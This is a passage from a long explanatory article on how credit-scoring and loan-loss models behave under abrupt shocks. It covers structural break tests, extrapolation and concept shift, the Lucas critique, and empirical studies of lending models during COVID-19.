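SSE₀ is the sum of squared errors for the single model, and SSE₁ is the sum for the two separate models. n is the number of observations, k is the number of parameters that may change, and m is the total number of parameters in the two separate models. Suppose a lender has 48 monthly default rates. If fitting one average gives a sum of squared errors of 60 and fitting two gives 53, F is 7 ÷ (53 ÷ 46), or about 6.1. Chance alone would produce a value above about 4 only 5% of the time, so the lender would conclude that the default rate changed.

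That conclusion holds only if the lender chose the date without looking at the default rates. Hansen (1992) illustrates the problem with the oil shock of 1974. Economists believe the shock slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards, so a test for a change in growth at that date can't confirm the effect by the usual standards. The same objection applies to a study that picks a conflict because the model did badly after it.

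Analysts who don't know the date can calculate F at every possible date and take the largest value, as long as they also use a higher cut-off. *Data-Driven Detection of Volatility Regimes and Sector-Level Asymmetry During Sovereign Default* (2026) simulated the 5% cut-off for such a search and got 8.62, compared with about 4 for a date fixed in advance. With a searched date, the lender's 6.1 would no longer count as evidence of a change.

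*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) recommends searching for a break only in the middle 70% of the data, because estimates near either end are unreliable. With 48 months of data, that excludes roughly the latest seven months, which are the ones a lender cares about just after a shock.

Covariate shift alone can also trigger the test, which is meant to detect changes in the relationship between features and outcome. In Hansen's example of US economic growth, the standard calculation gave a p-value of 0.008. A simulation that kept the observed features and also corrected for small samples gave 0.106, which is too high to establish a break.

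An estimated date has a margin of error. Hansen's best estimate for the break in the same growth data is the end of 1980, with a 90% confidence interval from spring 1979 to spring 1982. The size of fluctuations in growth changed more clearly in 1983, and the interval for that break extends at most two quarters either way. A more cautious method widens the 1983 interval to 13 years.

Some periods contain several breaks. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) presents an efficient algorithm that finds the set of break dates with the smallest total squared error. Adding a date never makes the fit worse, so analysts usually penalize each extra break. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021) provides a command for the statistics program Stata that tests for breaks, counts them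 and gives confidence intervals for their dates.

The sovereign default study applied Bai and Perron's method to the Sri Lankan stock market. The estimated default period began on 25 January 2022, five weeks before 1 March, the start date based on the policy calendar because the currency was floated that month. The largest break came in February 2020, with the onset of COVID-19. An analyst who treated everything before the default as one calm baseline would have included the pandemic in it.

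Data can also show that an event did not start the change attributed to it. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), researchers sorted US occupations into five groups by their exposure to language models and searched each group's monthly unemployment risk for breaks. All five groups had a break in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. As the title indicates, exposed jobs began to deteriorate before the release of ChatGPT, which people might blame for the decline.

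It is safer to date a shock from another series, such as unemployment claims, before looking at the model's performance than to search for the date that gives the largest fall in AUC. Even a stable model has better and worse months, and a search will find the split that best separates them. Testing 20 independent dates at a 5% error rate each gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, which lowers that figure, but it stays well above 5%. The search will also tend to exaggerate the fall at the chosen date, because it selects for large falls.

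### Comparisons for a dated shock

A well-chosen date still doesn't show that the event caused the difference. Loan applications change with the seasons, so comparing January and February 2020 with April and May 2020 picks up both the pandemic and the usual spring changes. Suppose DS between those months is 0.09 in 2020, and was 0.05 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2019. Most of the 2020 figure is the change the lender sees every year. Subtracting the usual value gives only a rough estimate of the rest, because distances don't simply add up.

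Placebo dates extend this idea to slow trends and chance. They work like the quiet-date split suggested earlier as a control for DS, except that the analyst repeats the whole comparison, including the buffer, at many quiet dates. If the real date were no different from 20 placebo dates, it would show the largest fall in AUC of the 21 about 5% of the time. The placebo periods must not overlap the shock, and 20 placebo dates a week apart amount to far fewer than 20 separate tests. Few lenders have enough history for 20 well-separated dates, but even three or four would show whether a fall of 0.03 is unusual.

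A test by the econometrician Donald Andrews, which Hansen describes, applies similar reasoning to the latest data. It compares a model's errors in the last few periods with its errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. Hansen used it on three years of forecasts of US growth, at eight forecast distances. One of the eight basic tests gave a p-value of 0.02, but he concluded that the evidence as a whole did not suggest instability.

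Varshavskiy and colleagues repeat their experiments on 51 random splits of each dataset and report the median AUC, which reduces the influence of a lucky or unlucky sample of loans. But every repeat uses the same dividing date and a single post-shock period, so the results don't show whether another date would have given a similar result or whether the model recovered.

### Pulses, steps and waves

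A shock may be a brief pulse, a permanent step or a series of waves. The table shows invented default rates for a lender whose rate was 5% before the event.

| Quarter after the event | Pulse | Step | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Average | 7% | 7% | 7% |

A before-and-after comparison shows the same rise, from 5% to 7%, for the step, the pulse and the waves. A lender that adjusted its predictions to 7% would be correct after the step. After the pulse, it would overestimate the risk in every quarter but the first, and during the waves it would be wrong in every quarter. Testing each quarter separately would reveal the difference.

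In *postshock*, a package for forecasting after shocks (Wang and Eck, 2026), the user can describe past events with indicators that equal 1 while the event has an effect and 0 otherwise. For an event at time τ, a point indicator equals 1 only when t = τ, a window of length ℓ equals 1 when τ ≤ t < τ + ℓ, and a step equals 1 whenever t ≥ τ. Several windows can represent waves. The software estimates the size of each effect, but the user supplies its timing, shape and length. If the user describes a short effect as a step, the estimate spreads it over all later months.

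Break tests have trouble with short shocks too. The stock market study required each segment to last at least 126 trading days, about half a year, and the study of unemployment risk required 12 months, so neither could identify the start and end of a two-month shock. The stock market study also fitted a model that switches between a calm and a turbulent state. It classed 83% of the default period as turbulent, compared with 40% of the COVID period and 1% of the time before. Turbulent spells lasted only 12 days on average, so even the default period was a series of separate spells.

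An event can stop affecting the data long before it ends. *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction* (2021) covers 61 countries over 38 weeks and finds that COVID-19 stopped affecting stock returns around the start of April 2020, while the pandemic was still spreading. The paper attributes the break to the bond-buying programmes that central banks had announced in late March. Share prices react faster than household finances, so this date is weak evidence of when the effect on borrowers ended.

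In a loan book, the 12-month outcome window also makes it harder to see when a shock ends. Suppose the shock raises the number of borrowers who reach 90 days behind only from July to September 2020. The extra defaults can then come from any loan signed between July 2019 and about May 2020, because the windows of older loans have closed and newer borrowers have not had time to fall 90 days behind. If the defaults are sorted by signing date, the three-month rise looks like a disturbance that lasts 11 months and starts well before the pandemic. Sorting them by the month in which they occurred places the rise in July to September 2020.

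## Why does an abrupt change break a tabular model?

A tabular model fails if no past applicant resembled the new one, or if similar applicants now default more or less often than they used to. Sudden events can cause either problem in five main ways, and one event often combines several.

### Feature values outside the training range

Many credit models are ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants with yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt payments take up more than 35% of income, and gives everyone in the same final group the same prediction. Once a value is above every threshold the trees use for it, a further rise doesn't change any answers, so the prediction stays constant. *Decision Trees*, in the user guide for the popular software library scikit-learn, warns that trees are therefore not good at extrapolation, or predicting beyond the range of the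 training data.

A linear model extends the trend in its training data to values outside the range of that data. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds of default. Suppose a lender's past applicants spent between 5% and 40% of their income on debt, and the fitted log-odds are −5 + 0.05 × that percentage. If interest rates then jump and people who spend 60% or more apply, the model still adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each percentage point.

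| Share of income spent on debt | Logistic regression | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 11.9% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 26.9% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 4.2% |

The models nearly agree about familiar applicants but differ by a factor of twelve at the bottom of the table, and the training data can't show which is closer to the truth. The log-odds rise without limit, and only the conversion to a probability keeps the prediction below 100%. A linear model of the loss in euros has no upper bound and can even predict a negative loss. In the mailing-list discussion *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, Olivier (2018) points out that a failure to extrapolate can be a benefit because it rules out absurd results such as negative ages.

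Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, measured how flat predictions affect accuracy. They turned 114 mathematics problems into tables, trained models on the rows with lower answers and tested them on the fifth with the highest answers. On the 100 simpler problems, the four tree ensembles had median R² values between −3.4 and −5.2, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average test answer. Ordinary linear regression scored −0.76, and a version that works with logarithms scored 0.53. The test favours models that extrapolate, because an arithmetic rule still holds beyond the training range and a credit relationship may not. It also mostly pushes the answers out of range rather than the features, whereas a loan's outcome cannot go out of range because it is always default or no default.

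Some tree models fit a separate linear model within each final group. According to Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, these linear models can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) caps predictions at the training range, which makes them flat again beyond it. Andonovikj and colleagues instead switch to a method that continues the trend but widens its margin of error as a case moves away from the training data. A lender could have a person review applications with a wide margin.

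On real data, the choice between trees and other models seems to matter less than the table above suggests. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, training on one group of cases and testing on another. No method consistently beat the standard tree ensembles. In most tasks, however, the two groups probably differed less sharply than applicants before and after a currency collapse.

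Features that describe the whole economy are especially risky. If the table includes the exchange rate and the currency collapses, every applicant's value for that feature falls outside the training range on the same day. A tree ensemble treats them all as if they had applied at the weakest exchange rate in its training data. A linear model adds the same large amount to everyone's log-odds, using a slope estimated from small movements. The damage depends on how heavily the model relies on that feature.

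### The same records, a different risk

Concept shift, as in the restaurant closure, can leave every feature looking normal. It often happens because a feature predicted default only through something the table doesn't record. Length of employment, for instance, may matter mainly because newer employees lose their jobs more often. For an applicant with features x:

P(default | x) = P(default | x, job lost) × P(job lost | x) + P(default | x, job kept) × P(job kept | x)

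Suppose 30% of borrowers who lose their job default, compared with 1% of those who keep it. In a normal year, 1% of long-standing employees and 5% of new ones lose their jobs, so their default risks are 1.3% and 2.5%. Then 20% of each group lose their jobs in a shutdown, and both risks rise to 6.8%. Job loss affects a borrower's default risk as much as before, but length of employment no longer separates safer borrowers from riskier ones, and the model still relies on it.

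A model can also err in the other direction. In a newsletter on credit risk during the pandemic, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS, 2022) reported that broad support measures and the unusual nature of the crisis had caused late payments to depart from their historical relationship with GDP and unemployment. A model that had learned to expect many defaults when unemployment rose could therefore predict too many.

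### A column that changes its meaning

A feature can keep its name and its range while the rules for recording it change. Suppose a credit register shows missed payments from the last three years until a new law limits it to the last twelve months. Under the old rule, 800 of 1,000 applicants had a clean record and a 2% risk, and the other 200 had missed payments and a 10% risk. The new rule gives half of the 200 a clean record. If they are as risky as the other half, the average risk among applicants with a clean record rises from 2% to 2.9%.

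No applicant has become more likely to default, so the lender should still expect 36 defaults. The model now predicts 28 because it scores 100 risky applicants as safe. It also ranks applicants less accurately, and its AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.59. A new rule can also redefine the outcome. For example, if a loan counts as defaulted after 60 days instead of 90, a model trained on the old definition predicts something the lender no longer measures.

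Forbearance, which let borrowers postpone payments without being recorded as in default, changed the meaning of payment records in this way during COVID-19. An international accounting rule already covered part of the problem. Under that rule, cited in the European Central Bank's letter to banks on measuring credit risk (ECB, 2020), a bank may not rely solely on late payments if it can obtain reasonable forward-looking information without undue cost or effort.

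### Different people behind the same record

A shock also changes who applies for loans and whom lenders accept. People with identical records still differ in ways that affect whether they apply.

Suppose that among applicants with a certain record, 80% have savings and a 1% risk, and 20% have no savings and a 6% risk. The table doesn't include savings, so the model correctly predicts the 2% average for all of them. During a crisis, half of the applicants with savings decide not to borrow. There are now 20 applicants without savings for every 40 with savings, and the average risk rises to 2.7%, although no individual has become riskier. Selection had the opposite effect in the loans from 2006 and 2010 discussed earlier, because stricter lenders accepted stronger borrowers within the same range of credit scores.

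A lending task in Gardner and colleagues' benchmark shows how much a change in the population can affect a model's accuracy. They trained models to predict whether homeowners would repay a credit line, using borrowers whom a third party had rated at one level of risk, and tested them on borrowers rated at another. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points, the second-largest fall among the 15 tasks. The split is artificial and probably harsher than most changes in a lender's applicants, but a lender that enters a new market during a crisis could face a similar change.

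### Borrowers and institutions respond

People also change their behaviour in response to an event or a policy. The classic statement of this problem for policy changes is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. At the time, economists estimated how spending, prices and output had moved with past policy, then used the same estimates to simulate new policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes such a model as

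y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables, θ is the set of estimated parameters and ε is random noise. The parameters summarize people's decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect policy to be. If λ describes the policy rule, θ is therefore a function of λ. A new rule changes θ as well as x, so a simulation that changes only x gives the wrong answer.

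His best-known example is the link between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce 0.5% more for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected. While they expect 2%, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%, and the relationship looks stable in past data. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, firms come to expect it and the gain disappears, but a model fitted to those data would still predict the gain.

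A lender could have the same problem with debt relief. In its past data, 80 of every 100 borrowers who fell 30 days behind caught up, so the model gives such borrowers a 20% chance of reaching 60 days. The government then promises to write off part of any loan that is 60 days overdue. If 15 of the 80 who could have caught up stop paying to qualify, the true chance rises to 35%. The 20% estimate was correct before the promise, when borrowers had nothing to gain from falling further behind.

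Lucas thought the problem was fundamental for comparing policies but only occasionally important for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters can keep updating their estimates. Most credit models make such short-term forecasts, looking only a year or so ahead. However, Lucas made an exception for changes that shift behaviour at once, such as an openly temporary income-tax surcharge. People know the surcharge will end, so they cut their spending by less than their income falls. A debt-relief scheme with a published start date looks much more like this exception than like slow adaptation.

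Economists disagree about how often the critique matters in practice. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on an argument by Leeper and Zha that if a policy change is modest enough, the public takes a long time to notice it, and the old estimates stay useful in the meantime. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) contrasts two readings of the statistical evidence on monetary policy. Lindé (2001) concluded that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples, while Rudebusch (2005) found the critique to be of modest importance and thought it unlikely that weak tests explained this finding. Leeper and Zha's argument seems sound for a lender facing a quarter-point rise in interest rates, but it offers little reassurance about a lockdown or a national payment holiday, which everyone notices immediately.

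People also change their behavior without any new policy. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), a study of epidemic forecasting, describes a loop in which rising case numbers make people more cautious, which lowers future cases. The same caution could empty restaurants before the government closes them, so a restaurant owner's risk may rise before the official date of the shock.

Lenders' own actions can affect the outcomes they are trying to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that some customers may also change their financial details to get a better score. Both effects exist in ordinary times, so a model trained on ordinary data partly captures them. But after a shock, many lenders may raise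 rates or refuse to refinance in the same month, and borrowers who had counted on a new loan to repay an old one may then default.

### Losing calibration without losing the ranking

Shocks of the same size can do very different kinds of damage. A model might correctly rate 500 loans at a 1% risk of default and another 500 at 3%. In one shock, every borrower's odds of default double. In another, the riskier group is unaffected and the safer group's risk rises to 4.8%, perhaps because most of the safer borrowers are long-standing employees in an industry that has shut down.

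| | Risk of the group rated 1% | Risk of the group rated 3% | Expected defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0% | 3.0% | 20 | 0.63 |
| Everyone's odds double | 2.0% | 5.8% | 39 | 0.63 |
| Only the safer group is hit | 4.8% | 3.0% | 39 | 0.44 |

When there are only two ratings and ties count as half, the AUC is ½ + ½ × (share of defaulters rated 3% − share of payers rated 3%). Before the shock, it is ½ + ½ × (15/20 − 485/980), or 0.63. If the odds of default double for both groups, both shares fall slightly and the AUC barely changes. If the shock hits only the safer group, most defaulters come from the group rated 1%, so the ranking becomes worse than guessing.

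After the odds double, the lender can make wrong decisions even though the ranking is intact. If loans lose money above a 4% risk, it should now refuse the group rated 3%, which it was right to accept before. Once the lender knows that the odds have doubled, it can correct a logistic regression by adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the constant term, which doubles everyone's predicted odds. Lucas describes economic forecasters doing much the same in the 1970s, shifting a model's constant term by its average recent error.

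The same correction would be misleading if the shock hit only the safer group. Doubling the predicted odds for every applicant would raise the expected number of defaults to 39, which matches the actual number. But the model would predict default risks of 2.0% and 5.8% for the two groups, when their true risks are 4.8% and 3.0%. A lender that checked only the total would think it had repaired the model while still preferring the riskier applicants.

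Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, mixes these two kinds of damage. Across Gardner and colleagues' 15 tasks, the loss of accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the change in how common the outcome was, and had no clear relationship with their measures of covariate or concept shift. This can be consistent with Liu and colleagues, who attributed most large losses to a changed link between features and outcome, because a change in the overall default rate usually involves a change in that link, as it did with the doubled odds. Neither finding shows how often the ranking broke down.

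### Why the errors stop cancelling out

Lenders can't tell exactly who will default, but in normal times the surprises largely cancel out, as when one borrower unexpectedly falls ill and another finds a better job. If the 1,000 loans above default independently, the standard deviation is 4.4 around an expected 20 defaults. For 100,000 such loans, it is 44 around an expected 2,000, so the typical error falls from 22% of the expected number to about 2%.

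A shock affects many borrowers in the same direction, so the prediction errors add up. If everyone's odds of default double, the smaller lender has 39 defaults instead of 20 and the larger one has about 3,900 instead of 2,000. Both underestimate their defaults by almost half, so the larger lender's size doesn't help. Lucas applies the same reasoning to prices. Differences between individual markets average out across many markets, but a movement common to all of them remains.

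The general formula for n loans is:

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Here σ² is the variance of a single loan's error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two loans. If ρ is zero, the variance of the average error shrinks towards zero as the lender adds loans. If ρ is 0.01, it never falls below 0.01 × σ², so a lender with 100,000 loans has no more protection from averaging than one with 100 independent loans. Lending across many industries and regions lowers ρ for a local shock, such as a factory closure, but does much less against a national lockdown.

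Shared errors also make tests on past data look more reassuring than they should. A lender that tests its model on 100,000 loans from one calm year will get a very precise estimate of the model's error in that year. Resampling those loans, a standard way to calculate a margin of error, accounts for random variation among borrowers but not for the possibility of a different economy, because every loan comes from the same one. The 100,000 loans therefore provide close to a single observation of the effect of economic conditions.

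## What happened to lending models under COVID-19?

COVID-19 was the first severe shock for many automated lenders, which had built their models on data from calm years. Researchers have since examined whether these lenders kept lending, whether their borrowers repaid and whether loss forecasts came true. Whether a lender kept lending does not show whether its model was still accurate.

### A US platform for small-business loans

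Fintech lenders make loans online and, unlike banks, take no deposits. *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) uses data from a US platform that connects small businesses with dozens of these lenders. The platform records applications, offers and completed loans separately, so the researchers could distinguish a fall in demand from a fall in supply.

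Twice as many businesses applied for loans in March 2020 as in March 2019, and their credit scores were no worse. Applications fell only towards the end of the month, when businesses began to consider the Paycheck Protection Program, a government loan scheme that became law on 27 March. By then, lending had already collapsed. For applicants with the same pre-pandemic characteristics, the chance of an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March. Completed loans in the last week of March were 80.3% below their February level.

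Lenders answered applications at least as quickly as before, which suggests that they were not swamped by a flood of them. Applicants who still received offers got much the same terms until the last week of March. A typical lender kept making as many loans as in February, then abruptly made almost none.

The collapse reached well beyond one platform. According to an industry report that Ben-David and colleagues cite, only six of 16 small-business fintech lenders were still operating in the third quarter of 2020. Total US digital lending fell from $16 billion in the last quarter of 2019 to $4 billion in the second quarter of 2020. Bank lending to small businesses did not fall noticeably.

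### Did the lenders lack money or trust in their models?

The researchers have explained the collapse in two ways. In the November 2022 revision of their working paper, they argue that lenders mainly ran out of money. Fintech lenders raise money from banks and investors, lend it, and either keep the loans or sell them. When borrowers stop paying, a lender's income falls and its loans lose value, and it may break the conditions of its own credit line. If it has pooled loans for investors, enough defaults can trigger a rule that sends all repayments to the investors, so the pool can no longer finance new loans.

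Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) emphasise the models instead in *Models behaving badly*, the published version of the study. They think lenders probably stopped lending because the new conditions had raised the risk that their models were miscalibrated. Their summary for the journal, which does not mention funding, describes lenders that kept using their old models without adjusting for the pandemic, then recognised that the models were inadequate and halted lending.

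The working paper and the published version differ largely in how they interpret the unchanged loan terms. The working paper weighed the funding explanation against greater uncertainty about individual borrowers. Lenders who thought their applicants had become riskier should have tightened their terms, favoured safer applicants and avoided the businesses most exposed to the pandemic. Offers did fall more for restaurants, and apparently more in places with lockdowns, but these differences explained only a small part of the drop, so the working paper favoured the funding explanation. The published version treats the same lack of adjustment as a sign that lenders were still following models with no information about the pandemic. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the evidence against uncertainty about borrowers does not weaken the model explanation, because a lender with an outdated model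 would not have adjusted its terms either.

The working paper's most careful test compares different lenders' decisions on the same application. A lender that usually accepts risky borrowers should be more likely to make an offer than a stricter one. In March 2020, however, strict lenders made offers to applicants whom lenient lenders had turned down. Since the applicant was the same, the applicant's risk cannot explain the difference. Ben-David and colleagues take this as further evidence of funding problems at the lenient lenders. The test shows that the cause lay with the lender, but it does not distinguish funding problems from a lender's loss of confidence in its own model.

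Lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally stopped lending first. The funding explanation predicts this, because their existing loans would default soonest. But these lenders also had the most to lose from a model that underestimated risk.

The prices of assets tied to fintech loans collapsed during March, which is more direct evidence that money became scarce. It doesn't fully separate the explanations, because investors may have stopped buying loans when they no longer believed the lenders' risk ratings. In that case, doubts about models would have caused the shortage. It would help to know how much cash and unused credit each lender had on the day it stopped lending. If many had plenty of both, the model explanation would be much stronger.

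The comparison with banks has a similar problem. Banks had deposits, which tend to flow in during a crisis, and they often knew their borrowers well enough to judge how the pandemic had affected them. Either advantage could explain why they kept lending.

The platform's records show directly that lenders withdrew credit, but repayment data would be needed to show that the models' predictions were wrong. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) makes this point about the published version, which concerns lenders' decisions rather than the later performance of their models. Government aid might have enabled many of the rejected businesses to repay, in which case a model that kept approving them could have been more accurate than the managers who switched it off.

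### Repayment in China

Chinese fintech lenders expanded after the outbreak, so their borrowers' repayments provide some of the missing evidence. *Shadow Banking in a Crisis* (Bao and Huang, 2021) compares loan records from three leading fintech lenders and one state-owned bank from July 2019 to June 2020. New lending rose at both types of lender, but more at the fintech lenders. The bank lent mostly to existing customers, while the fintech lenders also took on new ones, including more people with low incomes.

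Before the outbreak, between 2% and 5% of borrowers at both fintech lenders and banks were delinquent, meaning they had broken their repayment commitments. Five months after the outbreak, the rate was above 20% for fintech loans and still 4% for bank loans. A rise from 4% to 20% increases the odds of delinquency sixfold, so a model that still predicted 4% would be useless for setting reserves.

Delinquency can rise without any prediction error, because a lender may knowingly accept riskier borrowers and its model may correctly predict that more of them will fall behind. Bao and Huang found that neither first-time borrowers nor the severity of the pandemic in borrowers' cities could fully explain the increase. They also found that people who owed money to both a fintech lender and a bank gave priority to the bank. A fintech model could easily miss this change. Most borrowers pay every lender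 in good times, so past data contain little information about whom they would leave unpaid if money ran short.

The results on interest rates come closest to testing whether lenders still ranked borrowers correctly by risk. Before the outbreak, borrowers who paid higher rates were more likely to become delinquent at both the fintech lenders and the bank. Afterwards, the interest rate no longer predicted delinquency on fintech loans. If the fintech lenders set rates according to predicted risk, their predictions no longer ranked borrowers well. However, an interest rate is only a rough substitute for a model's score, because it can also depend on competition or the length of the loan. The comparison also covers only three fintech lenders and one bank, so a peculiarity of a single firm could affect it considerably.

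### Software and staff in US car lending

Khoei also has repayment data, and compares lending decisions made by software with those made by people. The study uses US car loans that lenders packaged for investors, because regulations require detailed reports on such loans, including how the lender approved them.

Lenders usually send different kinds of applicants to software and to staff, so simply comparing their default rates would be misleading. Khoei compares borrowers just above and just below credit scores where a lender's use of automation jumps. Suppose a lender automates 30% of its decisions just below a score of 720 and 60% just above it. Borrowers on either side of 720 are nearly alike. If the default rate is 0.3 percentage points higher just above 720, dividing that difference by the 0.30 increase in the share of automated decisions gives an estimated effect of automation of 1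 percentage point. Repeating the calculation for loans made before and after the pandemic began shows whether the effect changed.

Khoei found no significant difference in performance before the pandemic between loans approved automatically and loans approved by staff. After it began, automatically approved loans defaulted more often. Neither the incomes of the two groups of borrowers nor the extent to which lenders had verified them changed enough to explain this.

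The jumps in automation occur at fairly high credit scores, so this result provides little evidence about riskier borrowers. Khoei therefore also compared lenders that automated every decision with lenders that used both software and staff. Defaults rose at the fully automated lenders relative to the others, mainly among borrowers with below-median incomes or credit scores and among those who had borrowed a large share of the car's value.

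This is better evidence against automated lending than the platform study offers, because it concerns what borrowers did. But it compares whole lending processes, not just the model's predictions. After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger and longer relative to loans approved by staff. Khoei assumes that the software could not adapt and concludes that staff had become more cautious. But interest rates on the automated loans also rose relative to the others, so lenders were changing something about automated lending too. Larger loans and higher rates can both make default more likely, even if the model assessed every borrower correctly.

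The result also only compares automated loans with loans approved by staff. Automated loans could have done worse even if both kinds defaulted less than before the pandemic, and defaults on US car loans as a whole did fall in 2020 and 2021.

### Unemployment without defaults

*Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models* (Fritsch and Prescott, 2026) reports that defaults on car loans rose along with unemployment in the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions, but fell in 2020 even as unemployment soared. Earlier researchers attributed this to government payments and forbearance.

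Forbearance changes a borrower's payment record. Government payments instead give borrowers more money to repay their loans, so an unemployed borrower may pay on time with no help from the lender.

In the earlier example, 20% of both long-standing and new employees lose their jobs in a shutdown. Suppose government payments reduce the default risk after a job loss from 30% to 5%.

| | Long-standing employees | New employees | Average, if the groups are equally large |
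|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Shutdown without support | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Shutdown with support | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

A loss model that uses the unemployment rate and was trained on data from recessions without such support would predict a default rate of 6.8%, almost four times the actual rate. A scorecard that uses only the applicants' own records would still predict 1.9% on average, which is almost right. A lender that checked only its total defaults would therefore not notice that the scorecard still ranked new employees as riskier.

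### How far the forecasts missed

Fritsch and Prescott measured the error for a loss model that includes unemployment. They used a sample of US credit records with 296,388 car loans, observed every six months between 2000 and 2025. At each observation a loan is current, delinquent (30 to 89 days late), in default, or closed for another reason, such as early repayment. The model estimates the chance that a loan moves from one state to another within six months:

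ln(p_jk ÷ p_jj) = x × β_jk + z × γ_jk

Here p_jk is the probability of moving from state j to state k, and p_jj is the probability of staying in j. x contains the features of the borrower and the loan, and z contains the yearly changes in unemployment and house prices. The coefficients β and γ measure the effects of x and z.

To forecast defaults over two years, the model applies these probabilities four times, once for each half-year. Suppose 3% of current loans become delinquent in each half-year, 0.5% default and 10% close. Of the delinquent loans, 25% default, 40% become current again and 10% close. Out of 1,000 loans that start as current, 40 default within two years. If the model overestimates both the 3% and the 0.5% by a factor of 1.3, it predicts 52. Most of the extra defaults come from loans that pass through delinquency.

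The unemployment coefficient was very unstable. In 2006, Fritsch and Prescott's estimates implied that each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the relative risk of default by 16%. After 2020, the figure was 3%. Since these effects compound, a four-point rise would increase the risk by 81% with the 2006 estimate and by 13% with the later one.

With pre-pandemic parameters, the model's two-year default forecast for 2020–2021 was too high by up to 1 percentage point, or about 25% of the actual default rate, which implies a forecast of roughly 5% when about 4% of loans defaulted. The error was largest in percentage points for subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records, but largest relative to actual defaults for prime borrowers, who have strong ones. Cutting every prediction by the same proportion would therefore have corrected the total but left the forecasts too high for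 prime borrowers and too low for subprime borrowers.

Fritsch and Prescott conclude that forbearance explains only some of the unexpectedly good performance. The instability remained after they accounted for forbearance and added separate indicators for the pandemic period. A change in the mix of borrowers was not the main cause either. The effect of unemployment had also weakened during the 2007–2009 recession. Their first estimate, from 2006, relied on data with a single mild recession, so the 16% may never have been a reliable guide to severe ones. COVID-19 exposed this existing weakness and probably made it worse.

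These forecasts come from a research model that lenders may not have used. But the problem is relevant to real decisions because the Federal Reserve's stress test for car loans, which estimates banks' losses in a hypothetical recession, also includes unemployment and house prices. A bank that overestimates its losses sets aside money it doesn't need and may refuse borrowers who would have repaid.

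### Corrections by hand

Many banks manually adjusted their loss estimates during the pandemic. These adjustments, often called overlays, raise or lower the model's estimate. Suppose a bank has lent 1 billion euros, its model predicts that 5% of this will default within two years, and the bank usually recovers half of any defaulted amount. The model's expected loss is 25 million euros. If only 4% defaults, the loss is 20 million, and the ideal overlay would have been a deduction of 5 million.

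The bank could not have known this in spring 2020. If the government had ended its support early and 8% had defaulted, the loss would have been 40 million euros and the ideal overlay would have added 15 million. Label delay kept the bank from quickly checking which scenario was closer to the truth, and forbearance lengthened the delay by postponing some of the missed payments that would have revealed a default.

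Overlays also make it harder to study the models afterwards. A bank that sets aside the right amount may have an accurate model, or a poor model and a good overlay. To tell which, a researcher needs the model's original estimate and the adjustment as separate figures.

Khoei found that lenders using both software and staff to assess car-loan applications sent a larger share to staff after the pandemic began. The shift was modest, because existing staff had little spare time and hiring was slow. Khoei suggests that staff gave less weight to credit scores that forbearance had inflated, and that they could anticipate layoffs in the industries most affected. If so, they were correcting for changes in what credit scores meant and in how employment related to default. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, particularly for borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores, which compensated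 them for the model's lower reliability but did not improve the model.

### What UK banks reported

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) gives the results of an August 2020 survey. The 26 banks that took part held around 88% of all UK bank assets. About nine of them (around 35%) reported that the pandemic had harmed their machine-learning models' performance.

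This is useful evidence that the problem extended beyond a few online lenders, but weak evidence of how serious it was. Banks could describe an effect only as small or large, and the Bank of England warns that the answers do not measure how much the affected models mattered to a bank's business. The question also covered machine learning in general, which banks use to detect money laundering as well as to assess borrowers, so some of the nine may not have been describing credit models.

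The survey's date is another limitation. Because of label delay, a bank with a 12-month default definition could not yet have measured the accuracy of its predictions for pandemic loans in August 2020. The same was true of the other 65% of banks, so their answers are equally weak evidence that credit models held up.

The banks responded differently from the US fintech lenders. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report from the same survey that the number of machine-learning applications in use stayed the same or grew. Half of the banks expected the technology to become more important because of the pandemic. Any harm they had noticed evidently didn't persuade them to give up on the models.

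### Models that held up

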